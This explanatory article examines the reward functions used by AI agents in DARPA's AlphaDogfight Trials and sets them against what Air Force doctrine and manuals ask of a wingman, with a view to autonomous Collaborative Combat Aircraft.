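# What dogfight reward functions leave out: winning a duel compared with what commanders want from an autonomous wingman

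## What was the AlphaDogfight contest, and why compare it with a wingman's job?

In the AlphaDogfight Trials of 2019 and 2020, eight teams wrote AI programs that flew simulated F-16 fighters against each other one-on-one, armed only with a gun. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the US military, set up the contest. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) built the simulator and ran the events. The winner, a program from the company Heron Systems, then beat a graduate of the Air Force's F-16 Weapons Instructor Course in all five of their fights.

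The Air Force is now buying uncrewed jets to fly as wingmen for human pilots. A wingman flies in formation with a leader and supports the leader's mission. A commander wants one that protects the leader, avoids harming friendly forces, saves fuel and weapons, and takes only as much risk as the task warrants. The programs in the contest learned from a much narrower numerical score, given for pointing at one opponent and damaging it.

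### How a program learns to dogfight

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2023) describes entries that ranged from hand-written rules to end-to-end machine learning. Their entry for Lockheed Martin, which took second place, used reinforcement learning, as did Heron's.

In reinforcement learning, a program (the "agent") learns by trial and error. At first it moves the simulated stick and throttle roughly at random. The simulator works out where both aircraft go next and returns a number, the reward, calculated by a formula called the reward function. Over many fights, the agent becomes more likely to take the actions that led to larger total rewards. The simplest reward function for a dogfight rewards the agent for each moment it has the enemy in front of its gun. The reward function is the only indication the agent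 gets of what a dogfight is for.

What comes out of training is a policy, the learned rule that turns what the agent observes into control actions. Lockheed's policies took in such things as the altitude, speed and attitude of both aircraft, and 50 times per simulated second they set the aileron, elevator, rudder and throttle. With the enemy ahead and drifting left, for instance, a good policy rolls left and pulls. (Lockheed's agent in fact had three flying policies with different styles, and a fourth that chose among them ten times a second.)

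An agent rewarded only for damage learns slowly, because an aircraft under random control almost never gets its nose onto a moving opponent and so almost never receives a reward. The usual fix is to add shaping terms, which are extra rewards for intermediate behaviour. Drawing on advice from fighter pilots, Pope and colleagues rewarded the agent for turning its nose toward the opponent and getting behind the opponent's tail, and penalised it for flying too low.

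DeMay, White and colleagues (2022), in *AlphaDogfight Trials*, APL's own account of the contest, warn that reward shaping tends to encourage behaviour that the designer did not intend or that breaks the spirit of the game. It can also keep the agent from finding the best policy, since the designer has already filled in part of the answer. Lockheed, for example, rewarded its agent for closing on the enemy from behind, but an agent that earns points for closing fast may fly past its target and end up in front of the enemy's gun. The Lockheed team therefore made that reward fade at short range, and in a later version they added a penalty for getting too close. APL's engineers preferred to start their agents on easy tasks and raise the difficulty in steps, which they say can make shaping unnecessary.

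The last ingredient is self-play, in which the agent trains against earlier copies of itself. In APL's training system, the newest version fought a store of frozen past versions, facing the stronger ones more often. Once it won often enough, a copy of it joined the store. If one version learns to win with a hard left turn, the next has to learn to beat that turn. Lockheed's agent began with easy scripted opponents. Once it was winning more than it lost, the team added older versions of the agent and imitations of rival teams' programs, for a total of thirty opponents besides self-play. Some of the flying policies needed up to a month to reach their best, and a single training run included tens of thousands of fights, each against one enemy aircraft.

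### The contest and its results

DeMay and colleagues list three questions that the trials were meant to answer:

- Is it possible to teach an AI algorithm to fight within visual range?
- Can the government draw in a varied set of companies, including some that are not traditional defence contractors?
- Can an unusual programme structure speed up the development of AI?

The first of these is about flying, and the other two are about how the Pentagon finds and pays for technology. Those two explain some of the contest's odder features, such as a sports-style studio with commentators. The eight teams were Lockheed Martin, the Georgia Tech Research Institute, and the much smaller firms Aurora, EpiSci, Heron Systems, Perspecta Labs, PhysicsAI and SoarTech.

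The teams fought only against APL's agents in the first two events, in November 2019 and January 2020. The simplest agent, "Zombie", flew straight and level like a cruise missile, and the best had learned by self-play. The teams then fought each other in a round-robin in May 2020. The finals ran from 18 to 20 August 2020, online because of the pandemic. On the third day, the top four teams met in a knockout. Each match had 20 fights, and neither side started with an advantage.

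Each aircraft had a weapon engagement zone, the region in front of it where its gun counted as effective. This zone was a cone two degrees wide that began 500 feet ahead of the nose and ended at 3,000 feet, where it was only about 105 feet across. The simulator reduced an opponent's "health" while the opponent was inside the cone, faster at closer range, and did not track bullets. An aircraft lost when its health ran out or when it dropped below 1,000 feet, and a fight that reached five minutes was a draw.

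Heron beat Aurora 17 to 2 in one semi-final and Lockheed beat PhysicsAI 13 to 2 in the other. Heron then won the final 16 to 4, which DeMay and colleagues attribute to its aggressive and very accurate forward gun attacks. Pope and colleagues, on the losing Lockheed team, also point to how they trained their agent. They had trained some of its policies with ten times the normal health to give it more practice at shooting, and had left the opponent's health out of its observations and reward. They suspect that this taught it to prefer a good position for the next exchange over finishing off an opponent that was almost out of health. Many of the fights it lost ended with Heron's aircraft in that state.

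In the last match, a human pilot, call sign "Banger", flew against Heron's agent in a virtual-reality headset. The agent won all five fights, most of them within moments of the merge, the point at which the two aircraft first meet. The pilot survived the early passes only in the fifth, by manoeuvring hard out of the plane of the fight. Lockheed's agent also beat an instructor-course graduate 5 to 0.

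Five fights are a small sample, though if two opponents were evenly matched, a given side would win all five only about once in 32 tries. The bigger worry is that the simulator gave each agent the exact position, speed, attitude and health of its opponent at every instant, with no sensor noise. The organisers tried to compensate by giving the pilot an icon that pointed to the enemy when it was out of view and a display that flashed red when he was taking hits. But he still had to look, judge and react, and no real aircraft gets data that clean. DeMay and colleagues count perfect information among the contest's "unrealistic characteristics". They nonetheless answer yes to all three questions, and it is hard to disagree on the first. Within four months of the start, the leading programs were flying something like basic fighter manoeuvres (BFM), the standard manoeuvres of close one-on-one air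 combat. By the finals, most teams had agents that could fly them in attack, in defence and from an even start.

### Why DARPA began with the duel

DARPA regarded the duel as only one part of air combat. It ran the trials as a preliminary to a larger programme, Air Combat Evolution (ACE), which aimed to increase pilots' trust in autonomous aircraft. Pope and colleagues, including Daniel Javorsek, the Air Force officer who managed ACE at DARPA, explain why DARPA started with a dogfight. Pilots have to master the basic manoeuvres of close combat before moving on to harder missions, such as escort, defending a fixed point and attacking air defences, and the programme would train autonomous aircraft in the same order.

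This makes sense as a plan for building skill. A simulated duel costs little to run, has a clear winner, and runs faster than real time, which suits a method that needs so many repetitions. The analogy with pilot training has a weakness, though. A student pilot who starts on BFM already understands what a friend is, wants to get home, and can follow an order whose purpose nobody has explained, so the course adds skill to what is already there. An agent trained by reinforcement learning gets both its skill and its purpose from the same reward formula. Its trainers can therefore infer little from its success in the first stage about what it will do in the second, unless they also change what it is rewarded for.

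ACE aimed to go beyond one-on-one duels in simulation. DARPA (2020) announced contracts with Boeing, EpiSci, Georgia Tech Research Institute, Heron and PhysicsAI to extend the agents to fights of two against one and two against two. Testing was to move from simulation to small uncrewed aircraft and then to full-size ones, a step then planned for 2023. SoarTech was to measure how far pilots trusted the software. Tim Grayson, who directed the DARPA office in charge, described the programme as "ultimately focused on developing a protocol for teaching humans to trust autonomy", and a pilot's trust in a wingman depends on much more than how well it shoots.

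### The wingman, crewed and uncrewed

Fighters usually fly in formations, the smallest of which is a pair. The flight lead makes the tactical decisions. The wingman keeps position, watches the parts of the sky the lead can't, and attacks when and what the lead directs. A sortie can be judged a success even if the wingman never fires a shot.

The US Air Force wants uncrewed jets in that role, and its Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) programme is developing them to fly with crewed fighters such as the F-35A, the F-22A and the future F-47. Air Force Times calls them drone wingmen and lists their intended missions as strikes, reconnaissance, electronic warfare, and service as decoys that draw enemy fire away from piloted aircraft. Serving as a decoy is very different from fighting a duel, because a decoy is meant to be shot at. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Selects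 Both General Atomics and Anduril for CCA Production*, the aircraft are to fly themselves with minimal direction from the pilots they accompany, and to cost no more than a third as much as an F-35, or less than roughly $30 million each.

By early December 2026 the programme had moved from prototypes to production. In June the Air Force ordered two designs, General Atomics' FQ-42 and Anduril's FQ-44. It aims to have more than 150 aircraft by the end of the decade and eventually about 1,000, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*. In September the Secretary of the Air Force, Troy Meink, set a goal of at least 500 in service by 2032 (Military Times, *Vengeance and Fury*, 2026). MeriTalk's *Air Force Plans to Field 1,000 Autonomous Aircraft by 2032* reaches its total by adding 500 cheaper drones from a separate programme, and the plan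 still depends on money from Congress. The Air Force buys the autonomy software separately from the airframes. Six companies, including Lockheed Martin, are eligible to supply it. Anduril, Collins Aerospace and Shield AI already have production awards, and the Air Force is due to choose a primary supplier by summer 2027. Flight tests have also picked up. In October an F-22 pilot gave orders to an Anduril jet in flight, according to ExecutiveGov. *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (Stassis, 2026) reports the first CCA flight in a multi-aircraft formation, which included tactics for fighting beyond visual range. By the end of November both types had fired an AIM-120, a medium-range air-to-air missile (Rogoway, *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile*, 2026).

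A CCA will not necessarily carry the software that won in 2020, or anything descended from it. Gun duels are a small part of what these aircraft are for, and the vendors may be training them toward quite different objectives. The dogfight agents are worth close study because the Lockheed team, Pope and colleagues, published its reward function term by term, so anyone can check what is in it and what is missing. The team also connects its agent to a wingman's job. Based on how the agent flew in duels, they write that it could become a "trustworthy co-pilot or wingman" in situations where self-preservation matters most and head-on attacks are not feasible.

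The contest's score was a fair measure of duelling because it ranked the programs by how well they could shoot down one opponent whose position they always knew. But Heron's score of 16 to 4 would have been the same if its aircraft had burned twice the fuel, and no fight in the final included a flight lead who needed protecting or a friendly aircraft that might stray into the line of fire. The question is how much of a wingman's job such a score leaves out, and how an agent trained to maximize that score handles the missing parts.

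## What exactly were the dogfight agents rewarded for?

APL's simulator scored every fight, but it gave points too rarely for an untrained agent to learn from them. Lockheed Martin and Heron therefore each wrote their own training reward, and each needed a way to decide which of its trained agents to enter. Lockheed published its training reward and selection results in full, while Heron has described its methods only in interviews and public remarks.

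### The contest's score

The simulator worked out damage from position alone. By the rule that Pope and colleagues give, an opponent inside the two-degree cone, at a distance of d feet, loses health at a rate of

(3000 − d) / 2500 per second

as long as d lies between 500 and 3,000. The rate is 1.0 at 500 feet, 0.8 at 1,000 feet, 0.4 at 2,000 feet and only 0.04 at 2,900 feet, so a second of good aim at the near end of the cone does 25 times as much harm as a second near the far end. Closer than 500 feet, the damage drops abruptly to zero.

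The agents had no trigger, since any opponent in the cone took damage automatically. In Aviation Week's *DARPA*, Benjamin Bell, the lead developer of Heron's agent, says this meant they didn't have to teach the agent when to fire, for which the training data are "really sparse". Bell describes a one-degree cone, which seems to be the same cone measured from its centre line to its edge. Pope and colleagues call getting the opponent into the cone a "gun snap", because no gun is actually fired in the simulation.

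Dropping below the 1,000-foot minimum altitude (the "hard deck") counted as a defeat just as a shootdown did, so an agent could win without hitting anything. Bell says in Aviation Week that Heron's agents dropped below the hard deck in almost half of their defensive situations in the earlier trials, and that the team focused on getting that number to zero for the finals. The human pilot tested the agent in the fifth fight by taking the combat down to the minimum altitude, but the agent stayed above it.

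During a fight, the simulator also returned a reward equal to the average total damage the agent had dealt. It subtracted nothing for damage received, so being hit affected the reward only because an aircraft with no health left can do no more damage. DeMay and colleagues describe the simulator's output a little differently, as a true score at the end of the game. Under either description, an untrained agent gets almost all zeros.

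### Lockheed's shaping terms

Lockheed filled the gap with shaping terms, most of which depend on two angles. The track angle is measured from the agent's nose to the opponent, and is 0° when the agent points straight at the opponent. The adverse angle is measured from the opponent's tail to the agent, and is 0° when the agent is directly behind the opponent and 180° when it is directly in front.

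In the formulas below, T and A are the track angle and the adverse angle divided by 180, so that each runs from 0 to 1. The distance d and the height h are in feet, and v is the closing speed in feet per second. Most of the terms also contain a smooth switch,

S(x, a, m) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(x − m)))

which is near 0 when x is well below m, exactly one half at m, and near 1 when x is well above m. A larger a makes the switch sharper.

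| Term | Formula |
| --- | --- |
| Track angle | −T^λ |
| Relative position | (T − 2) · S(A, 18, 1/2) − T + 1 |
| Closure | (v / 500) · [1 − S(A, 18, 1/2)] · S(d, 1/500, 2900) |
| Gun snap made | G(d) · [1 − S(T, 100000, 1/180)] |
| Gun snap suffered | H(d) · S(A, 800, 178/180) |
| Minimum altitude | −4 · [1 − S(h, 1/20, 1300)] |
| Too close | −2 · [1 − S(A, 18, 1/2)] · [1 − S(d, 1/50, 800)] |

G(d) and H(d) set how much a gun snap counts at each distance. G(d) is b · S(d, 1/50, 1000) below 1,950 feet and b · [1 − S(d, 1/50, 2900)] from there on. H(d) is c · S(d, 1/35, 400) below 2,250 feet and c · [1 − S(d, 1/200, 4100)] from there on. The weights b, which is positive, and c, which is negative, differ from policy to policy.

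Two lines of this table differ from the formulas Pope and colleagues printed, because those formulas contradict their text and the table follows the text. Their formula for a gun snap suffered has an extra minus sign in front, which turns a weight of −3 into a reward of +3 for being shot at, although they describe the term as a penalty. Their "too close" formula has S(d, 1/50, 800) where the table has 1 − S(d, 1/50, 800). As printed, it would penalise an agent for following its opponent at a comfortable distance and barely penalise it for crowding in, which is the opposite of what they describe. These are probably mistakes in the write-up and not in the program, since an agent trained to seek out enemy fire is unlikely to have reached the final.

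The closure formula has problems too. According to the paper's text, this term also penalises the agent for letting the opponent close in from behind, but the formula gives about zero then. The paper defines closure as the rate of change of distance, which is negative when an aircraft approaches, but the reward makes sense only if approaching counts as positive. It isn't clear what the program did with an opponent closing from behind, so the table leaves the formula as printed.

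Most of what fighter pilots taught the team went into the relative-position term. An agent gets +1 when it is directly behind its opponent and pointing at it, 0 when it is directly behind but pointing the opposite way, and −1 when it is well inside the opponent's forward half, wherever its own nose points. The closure term encourages the agent to approach from behind. The reward for closing at 500 feet per second (about 300 knots) falls from nearly 1 when the opponent is 5,000 feet away to 0.5 at 2,900 feet and 0.02 at 1,000 feet.

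For gun snaps made, the angle switch is almost a step at one degree, the edge of the contest's cone. Lockheed made the penalty for gun snaps suffered cover a wider area. It begins about two degrees off the opponent's nose and reaches past 4,000 feet, where the contest's gun did no damage, so the agent learned to keep a margin. The altitude penalty also has a margin. It is −2 at 1,300 feet and almost −4 at 1,200 feet, well above the altitude at which the agent would lose.

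### Why two of the policies attacked from any side

Lockheed's agent had three flying policies and a selector that switched between them, each with its own mix of reward terms. The Control Zone policy tried to reach the region behind an opponent's tail where, according to pilots, the opponent cannot dislodge it. The Conservative Shooter tried to keep scoring even if each hit did little damage, and the Aggressive Shooter went for the close shots that did the most damage.

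| Term | Control Zone | Conservative Shooter | Aggressive Shooter | Selector |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Relative position | yes | no | no | no |
| Track angle | only as part of relative position | yes, λ = 4/9 | yes, λ = 4/9 | yes, λ = 1 |
| Closure | yes | no | no | no |
| Gun snap made (b) | 3 | 3 | 4 at 1,000 feet, falling to 2 at 2,900 | 5 |
| Gun snap suffered (c) | −3 | −3 | −4 at 400 feet, shrinking to −2 at 4,100 | −5 |
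| Minimum altitude | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Too close | yes | no | no | no |

The shooters get a penalty for pointing away from the opponent instead of the Control Zone policy's relative-position term. For an agent 2,000 feet away and aimed exactly at its opponent, the relative-position term is +1 if the agent is dead astern and −1 if it is head-on. The shooters' penalty, the track-angle term, is zero in both positions because it depends only on where the agent's own nose points. A shooter therefore gets no reward for reaching the opponent's tail in itself, and maneuvering there takes time it could spend scoring.

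Pope and colleagues attribute the shooters' habit of attacking from all sides, including head-on, to a reward that does not depend on the adverse angle. One part of the reward, the penalty for gun snaps suffered, does depend on it, but only within a couple of degrees of the opponent's nose. Ten degrees off the nose, a frontal shot earns a shooter exactly as much as a shot from behind. Directly head-on, with both aircraft on target at 2,000 feet, the Conservative Shooter gets +3 for its own hit and −3 for the opponent's, for a total of zero. If it turned its nose away while the opponent kept aiming, it would get only the −3. The reward therefore encourages it to answer a head-on attack with one of its own, unless it can get out of the line of fire.

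The exponent of 4/9 pushes the shooters toward precise aim. Improving from ten degrees off target to one degree is worth about 0.18, compared with 0.05 under an exponent of 1. Lockheed added to this effect by starting every training fight for the shooters with one aircraft already in the other's cone, so they practised the exchange of fire far more than the approach to it. The Control Zone policy started half of its fights from random positions.

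The selector's reward also lacks the relative-position term. Its two gun-snap terms outweigh all the others, which Pope and colleagues intended, to keep the selector aligned with the contest's scoring. Any preference the whole agent had for the opponent's tail came from the Control Zone policy, and only while the selector had that policy switched on. In its 5–0 win over the human pilot, the agent took aggressive shots from head-on and from the side, and took the control zone when the pilot's mistakes made it available.

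### Where the training reward parted from the score

The contest's damage rule and Lockheed's reward for hits differ at short range. In the contest, a hit does more damage as the distance shrinks toward 500 feet. In Lockheed's formula, G(d) falls to half its full value at 1,000 feet, 12 percent at 900 feet and 2 percent at 800 feet. The penalty for being hit stays close to its full size down to 500 feet.

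When two aircraft are nose to nose, each with the other in its cone, the selector's gun terms at 2,000 feet are +5 and −5, so the exchange is even. At 800 feet they are about +0.1 and −5. The contest's rule still treats the exchange at 800 feet as even, because each side loses health at 0.88 per second, but the training reward penalizes the agent heavily.

This fits what happened in the final. Lockheed's agent got 7 percent more gun snaps than Heron's, but from farther away on average, so each one did less damage. It also seemed to break off its attack inside 800 feet to set up for the next exchange, while Heron's agent kept attacking. Pope and colleagues blame the tenfold health they used in training and the missing information about the opponent's health. Their formulas suggest another cause, since the agent earned almost nothing for hits at the range where it broke off. The "too close"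 penalty also has its midpoint at 800 feet, but it applies only behind the opponent, so it can't explain a retreat from a head-on pass. This inference depends on the printed formulas, two of which have the wrong sign. If it is right, part of Lockheed's loss came from a gap between its training reward and the contest score, even though Lockheed could read exactly how the contest was scored.

Training algorithms of this kind also discount later rewards, and Lockheed multiplied a reward by 0.99 for every step the agent had to wait for it. The flying policies took 50 steps a second, so a reward two seconds away counted for about 37 percent of its value and one ten seconds away for less than 1 percent. The selector took ten steps a second, so its rewards lost value more slowly, but a reward one minute away still kept only about 0.2 percent of its value. Adding a reward for something long after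 the fight, such as getting home, would therefore have changed very little unless that reward had been enormous.

### Heron's "very simple reward scheme"

In Overt Defense's *Exclusive Interview*, Heron's vice president, Brett Darcey, says the winning agent had a "very simple reward scheme" that came down to the track angle and distance to the target, with "some other things built off of that". He doesn't give a formula or weights, or say what the other things were, so the interview doesn't show whether Heron penalised its agent for being hit or for flying low, or how it balanced aim against distance. The work on hard-deck losses may have involved a new penalty, but Bell doesn't say so.

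Heron has said more about how it trained the agent. It began with soft actor-critic, the algorithm Lockheed used, and got stuck. Around February or March 2020 it switched to another standard algorithm, proximal policy optimization, and practically restarted training, using what it had learned about what works. The agents fought in a league, which Darcey compares to the one used to train AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft II. The final agent trained for about five weeks against 102 others. According to Tech Monitor, Bell said in a question-and-answer session after the dogfight that Heron used only reinforcement learning and did not try to mix in any expert systems.

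According to Darcey, the submitted agent had 31 years of flight time. (The published figures don't fit together very well. Aviation Week reports at least four billion training examples, and if these were steps of a tenth of a second, as Darcey thought, four billion of them would come to about 13 years.)

Bell says in Aviation Week that the members of the league differed in their neural networks, their ways of controlling the aircraft and their rewards. This makes the phrase "Heron's reward" slightly ambiguous. Darcey's description is the best guide to the reward the winner learned from, but some of the agents it trained against had different rewards. The variety was deliberate, and Bell credits it for the winner's ability to beat any opponent it met.

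Heron also limited its agent to moving the controls about ten times a second, while many rivals seemed to use fifty. Aviation Today (2020) quotes Bell as explaining that an agent with this limit has to line up a shot so that its path over the next three seconds keeps the opponent in the cone. The aim throughout was to hold the cone on the target, and Heron's agent did this more steadily than Lockheed's. Bell says Heron won many of their head-on exchanges in the fractions of a second when Lockheed's nose had drifted off target.

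Nobody at Heron programmed the head-on attack. Darcey guesses that the agents in the league became so good at BFM that they could rarely get a steady shot at each other, and many fights ended in draws. Some agents then found that they could shoot at the first pass, and these had the highest win rates. "We picked the winners," he says, "and the winners were those agents." Heron's agent could still fight conventionally, getting behind Lockheed's agent or the human pilot and shooting from there when they declined the head-on pass.

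A reward for track angle and distance would allow this tactic because neither quantity depends on which way the opponent is facing. Lockheed's shooters learned it for the same reason. Darcey's story gives another reason the tactic may have emerged. But Heron published no comparison runs, such as one with a reward for getting behind the opponent, so nobody outside the company can say how much of the behaviour came from the reward and how much from the league.

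Other teams had started from what pilots told them. The Georgia Tech Research Institute (GTRI, 2020) interviewed fighter pilots, who stressed getting behind the opponent and staying there, and turned their experience into mathematics for its agent. GTRI finished sixth, while Heron won by facing its opponents and shooting.

Part of the pilots' preference comes from a risk that the simulation left out, so they weren't necessarily wrong. In training, pilots may not pass within 500 feet of each other or take gun shots from angles beyond 135 degrees, which rules out head-on attacks. The simulation didn't enforce these limits, which both aircraft "were violating routinely", as DARPA's Daniel Javorsek says in Aviation Week. The limits wouldn't apply in real combat, but the danger of a collision would remain. An agent has no reason to avoid near misses if its reward doesn't penalize them.

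### Choosing the agent to enter

Lockheed built thirteen versions of its complete agent and tested each in 100 fights against each of three opponents: the agent's first version, the Conservative Shooter flying alone, and the Aggressive Shooter flying alone. The team picked these opponents because they resembled earlier versions of its competitors' agents. It flew 50 starting situations from both sides, with a nearly equal mix of good, bad and even positions for the agent. Lockheed entered version 9b in the contest, which had the largest margin of wins over losses.

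The table shows six of the thirteen. In all of them, the selector's reward included the two gun-snap terms, and the second column lists what else it included. Draws are the fights left over after wins and losses.

| Version | Other terms in the selector's reward | Flying policies | Wins | Losses | Draws | Wins minus losses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | adverse angle, altitude | 2 | 157 | 105 | 38 | 52 |
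| 6 | adverse angle, altitude | 2 | 169 | 74 | 57 | 95 |
| 7 | track angle, altitude | 3 | 181 | 70 | 49 | 111 |
| 9b | track angle, altitude | 3 | 191 | 57 | 52 | 134 |
| 10 | none | 3 | 150 | 59 | 91 | 91 |
| 11b | track angle, altitude | 3 | 184 | 58 | 58 | 126 |

The lead of 9b over 11b is too small to mean much. If the fights were independent, two equally good versions would typically differ by roughly 19 points by chance. Version 9a, identical to 9b except for one day less training, scored 116.

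Version 10 is more interesting, because Lockheed stripped its selector's reward down to the gun-snap terms and so brought it closest to pure damage. It lost about as often as 9b did but won 41 fights fewer, and the difference went into draws. It looks as if the small penalty for pointing away from the opponent helped the agent finish fights. This isn't a clean experiment, since version 10 also used a Control Zone policy with an extra week of training and the paper reports only one run. But version 11b had the same three flying policies as version 10, and with the track-angle and altitude terms restored it went back to 184 wins. (Lockheed also changed 11b's mix of starting positions.)

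The first six versions had one more term at the top level, a penalty of −A for not being behind the opponent. In version 7, Lockheed replaced it with the penalty for not pointing at the opponent and also added the third flying policy, so the jump from 95 to 111 can't be credited to either change alone. This left the top level with no separate term for the pilots' rule about the tail. The team revised its rewards based on how many fights its agents won.

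Win rates also decided when Lockheed's agent moved on to harder opponents in training, and APL rated its training agents with Elo, the system that ranks chess players by their results. A former pilot and an Air Force officer watched recordings of Lockheed's flying policies, and the team adjusted the rewards until the behaviour satisfied them. The two experts could notice problems that win rates didn't measure, but only problems that arise in a duel, because the recordings showed only duels.

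### A wingman's priorities in the duel

A duel agent's objective can leave out something a commander wants a wingman to value for either of two reasons. The simulation may already include it but the reward has no term for it, in which case the designer only has to write one. Or it may be missing from the simulation, and someone has to build it before any reward can refer to it.

Fuel belongs to the first group. The simulator tracked the fuel load, and Lockheed fed it to the flying policies but not to the selector, and did not include it in the reward. Of the six priorities in the table below, Lockheed rewarded only the agent's own survival, through penalties for gun snaps suffered and for low flight, though the policies received no reading of the aircraft's own health. Heron's unpublished reward terms could have included fuel but not a flight lead, because its agent flew in the same simulator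 and, according to Darcey, had no way of accepting input from a human or anyone else.

| What a wingman must value | Status in Lockheed's duel agent | Details |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Its own survival, in proportion to the task | Rewarded | Fixed penalties for being in the opponent's line of fire and for flying low, the same in every fight |
| Fuel | Observed but unrewarded | The flying policies received the fuel load; no term used it |
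| Weapons | Absent from the simulation | No trigger and no count of rounds |
| Other friendly aircraft | Absent from the simulation | Each fight contained the agent and one enemy |
| The flight lead | Absent from the simulation | No leader to protect and no orders to follow |
| The mission | Absent from the simulation | No objective beyond defeating the opponent within 300 seconds |

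## What does a commander ask of a wingman?

Most of what Lockheed's reward left out is routine work in a fighter squadron. Air forces describe that work in manuals for pilots and explain the purpose of the flying in doctrine, their official guidance for commanders.

### The standing duties

The U.S. Air Force's *F-16 Combat Aircraft Fundamentals* (1996) is an advisory handbook that explains how two fighters work together in a fight. The wingman's duties include keeping position, watching the sky, attacking when directed, helping the lead plan the mission, backing up the lead's navigation and supporting the lead's attacks. The handbook is thirty years old, so some of its tactics are probably out of date, but the duties have held up better. The Air Force's *F-16—Operations Procedures* (2026), which is mandatory, requires flight leads to brief each member's responsibilities before a flight and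 review them afterwards.

When a pair meets an enemy at close range, one aircraft becomes the "engaged" fighter and the other the "supporting" fighter. Only one may attack at a time. The better-placed aircraft attacks, so a wingman may do the shooting while the lead supports. The lead still decides whether to fight and who engages, and can call off the wingman's attack or take it over. A wingman may not start manoeuvring to attack an enemy in sight until the lead gives clearance.

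The supporting pilot keeps the engaged fighter in sight, reports their own position, looks for other enemies and stays ready to take over. The U.S. Air Force recommends doing this from two to three miles away and at least 4,000 feet above or below the fight. A pilot much closer may come under fire and has too little room to turn in for a shot, while a pilot directly overhead ends up watching the fight instead of the sky around it. The Air Force's general rule is "don't put the fight on the nose unless you are taking a shot", so on the way out to this position the pilot keeps the fight to one side and behind, at three to five o'clock or seven to nine o'clock.

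Lockheed's two shooter policies would have lost points for flying like this. Their formula penalizes a supporting wingman's normal position, with the enemy 90 to 150 degrees off the nose, nearly as heavily as running away. The track-angle penalty there is between −0.73 and −0.92, and the worst possible value, for pointing directly away, is −1. This isn't a flaw in the policies as duellists, because they weren't designed to support another aircraft.

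Shooting comes with conditions. The enemy has to be in the supporting fighter's weapon engagement zone, the shot has to fit the lead's plan, and it must not endanger the engaged fighter. The pilot also has to know what the target is. The U.S. Air Force's *Counterair Operations* (2019), its doctrine for fighting enemy aircraft and missiles, divides identification into three levels: whether a contact is friendly, hostile or neutral, what type of aircraft it is, and what it intends to do. The information may come from sensors on land, in the air or in space, because a pilot who fires at long range can't check by looking. (The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-01* (2023) has since replaced this edition.)

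Wingmen also have to report their fuel state. In the U.S. Navy's *Wingman*, a training text for student pilots, they check their fuel often, tell the lead when they reach "joker" and "bingo", and get an acknowledgement each time. Joker is an early warning, and bingo is the level at which an aircraft must leave to get home with its planned reserve. The lead needs these reports to plan around a wingman's fuel shortage.

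A wingman's last standing duty is to stop fighting when required. In practice combat, a "knock-it-off" call ends the whole exercise and a "terminate" call ends one fight within it. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Operations Rules and Procedures* (2022) require a knock-it-off when, for example, a dangerous situation is developing, a pilot loses track of the situation, or an unbriefed flight enters the area and makes the mission unsafe. The U.S. Navy's *Air Combat Maneuvering* adds radio failure and any breach of the training rules, which are the safety limits for practice combat. Everyone then stops manoeuvring, acknowledges the call and moves to a safe altitude, including a pilot who was about to win. After a real kill, the pilot who is most aware of the surroundings leads the way out, usually the supporting pilot, who may not have fired.

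### Commander's intent and acceptable risk

These duties apply to every flight. A wingman learns the purpose of a particular flight from the commander's intent, which U.S. Air Force mission-command doctrine defines as a "clear and concise statement" of, among other things, an operation's purpose and desired end state. The commander says what to do and why, and subordinates work out how. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the doctrine also says that everyone should share an understanding of how much risk is acceptable. The U.S. Air Force's *Mission Command* traces the idea to Helmuth von Moltke, the nineteenth-century Prussian general, who gave subordinate commanders an overall intent without tying them to a single approach.

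Suppose a commander stations four fighters north of a tanker aircraft to protect it, and the enemy comes from the east. Pilots told only to patrol the northern line will stay there, but if they know the line exists to protect the tanker, they will move without needing to ask first. They may not be able to ask. FlightGlobal reports that the Air Force appears to be preparing for wars in which top commanders lose contact with pilots at the front and pilots may have to keep radio silence.

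Too much contact with commanders has also caused trouble. The Air Force's counterair doctrine reprints a passage by the historian Benjamin Lambeth about the first six months of major combat in Afghanistan. He writes that senior officers far from the battle often intervened "simply because they could", and that fast-moving targets sometimes got away while requests and approvals moved through the chain of command.

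A commander's intent gives a pilot freedom within limits. Air Force Times' *Airmen need more trust, autonomy to win next wars* (2023) reported that the Air Force published new doctrine on mission command that year and warned that the policy was no "license to ignore commander's intent or take unauthorized or unnecessary risk". A wingman therefore has to know which risks the commander considers necessary.

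In the U.S. Air Force, one of the air commander's first decisions is how much control of the air the operation needs and how much risk to accept in getting it. Planners then weigh the danger to friendly forces against the expected gain from an attack and the danger of leaving the target alone. A nuclear missile launcher, for instance, would normally justify diverting aircraft from a surface-to-air missile site that poses a less immediate threat. The acceptable level of risk depends on the objective and the circumstances, so a pilot can't learn one level in training and apply it for a whole career.

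### How a briefing turns intent into instructions

The flight lead passes all this on in a briefing that starts at least an hour and a half before takeoff. Under the current U.S. Air Force procedures for the F-16, it has to cover five subjects:

- weather and notices to pilots
- emergency procedures
- mission priorities and the management of tasks
- significant rules, such as the rules of engagement
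- each member's responsibilities, including how the aircraft will avoid each other in every phase and what to do when one pilot loses sight of another

According to the 1996 handbook, a good objective specifies an action, the conditions in which the pilot performs it, and a standard for judging it, such as reaching the target within 30 seconds of the planned time. The objective of a fighter escort is to protect other aircraft, while a fighter sweep is meant to find and destroy enemy aircraft in an area. Shooting down an opponent would be the purpose of a sweep, but on an escort it would only be a way to protect the other aircraft.

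Rules of engagement set out when, and within what limits, forces may start or continue to fight. These limits are political and legal as well as military. The Air Force wants the rules to communicate the commander's intent without being so tight that the mission fails. In recent wars, the rules have tended to become stricter as the fighting died down, so a shot that was allowed early in a war may be forbidden later.

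Commit and abort criteria turn the commander's acceptable risk into rules for a pair of aircraft. Commit criteria define when the flight will turn toward an enemy group and fight it, and abort criteria define when it will break off or go home. The Air Force keeps detailed F-16 tactics in a companion volume classified secret, so the numbers here are invented. An escort leader might commit against any group of up to four fighters that comes within 40 miles of the bombers, and abort if either escort is down to one missile or loses its radar. If the commander told the same leader that the bombers had to get through almost regardless of losses, the limit might rise to eight fighters and the missile condition might be dropped, even though the pilots, their skills and the aircraft were the same.

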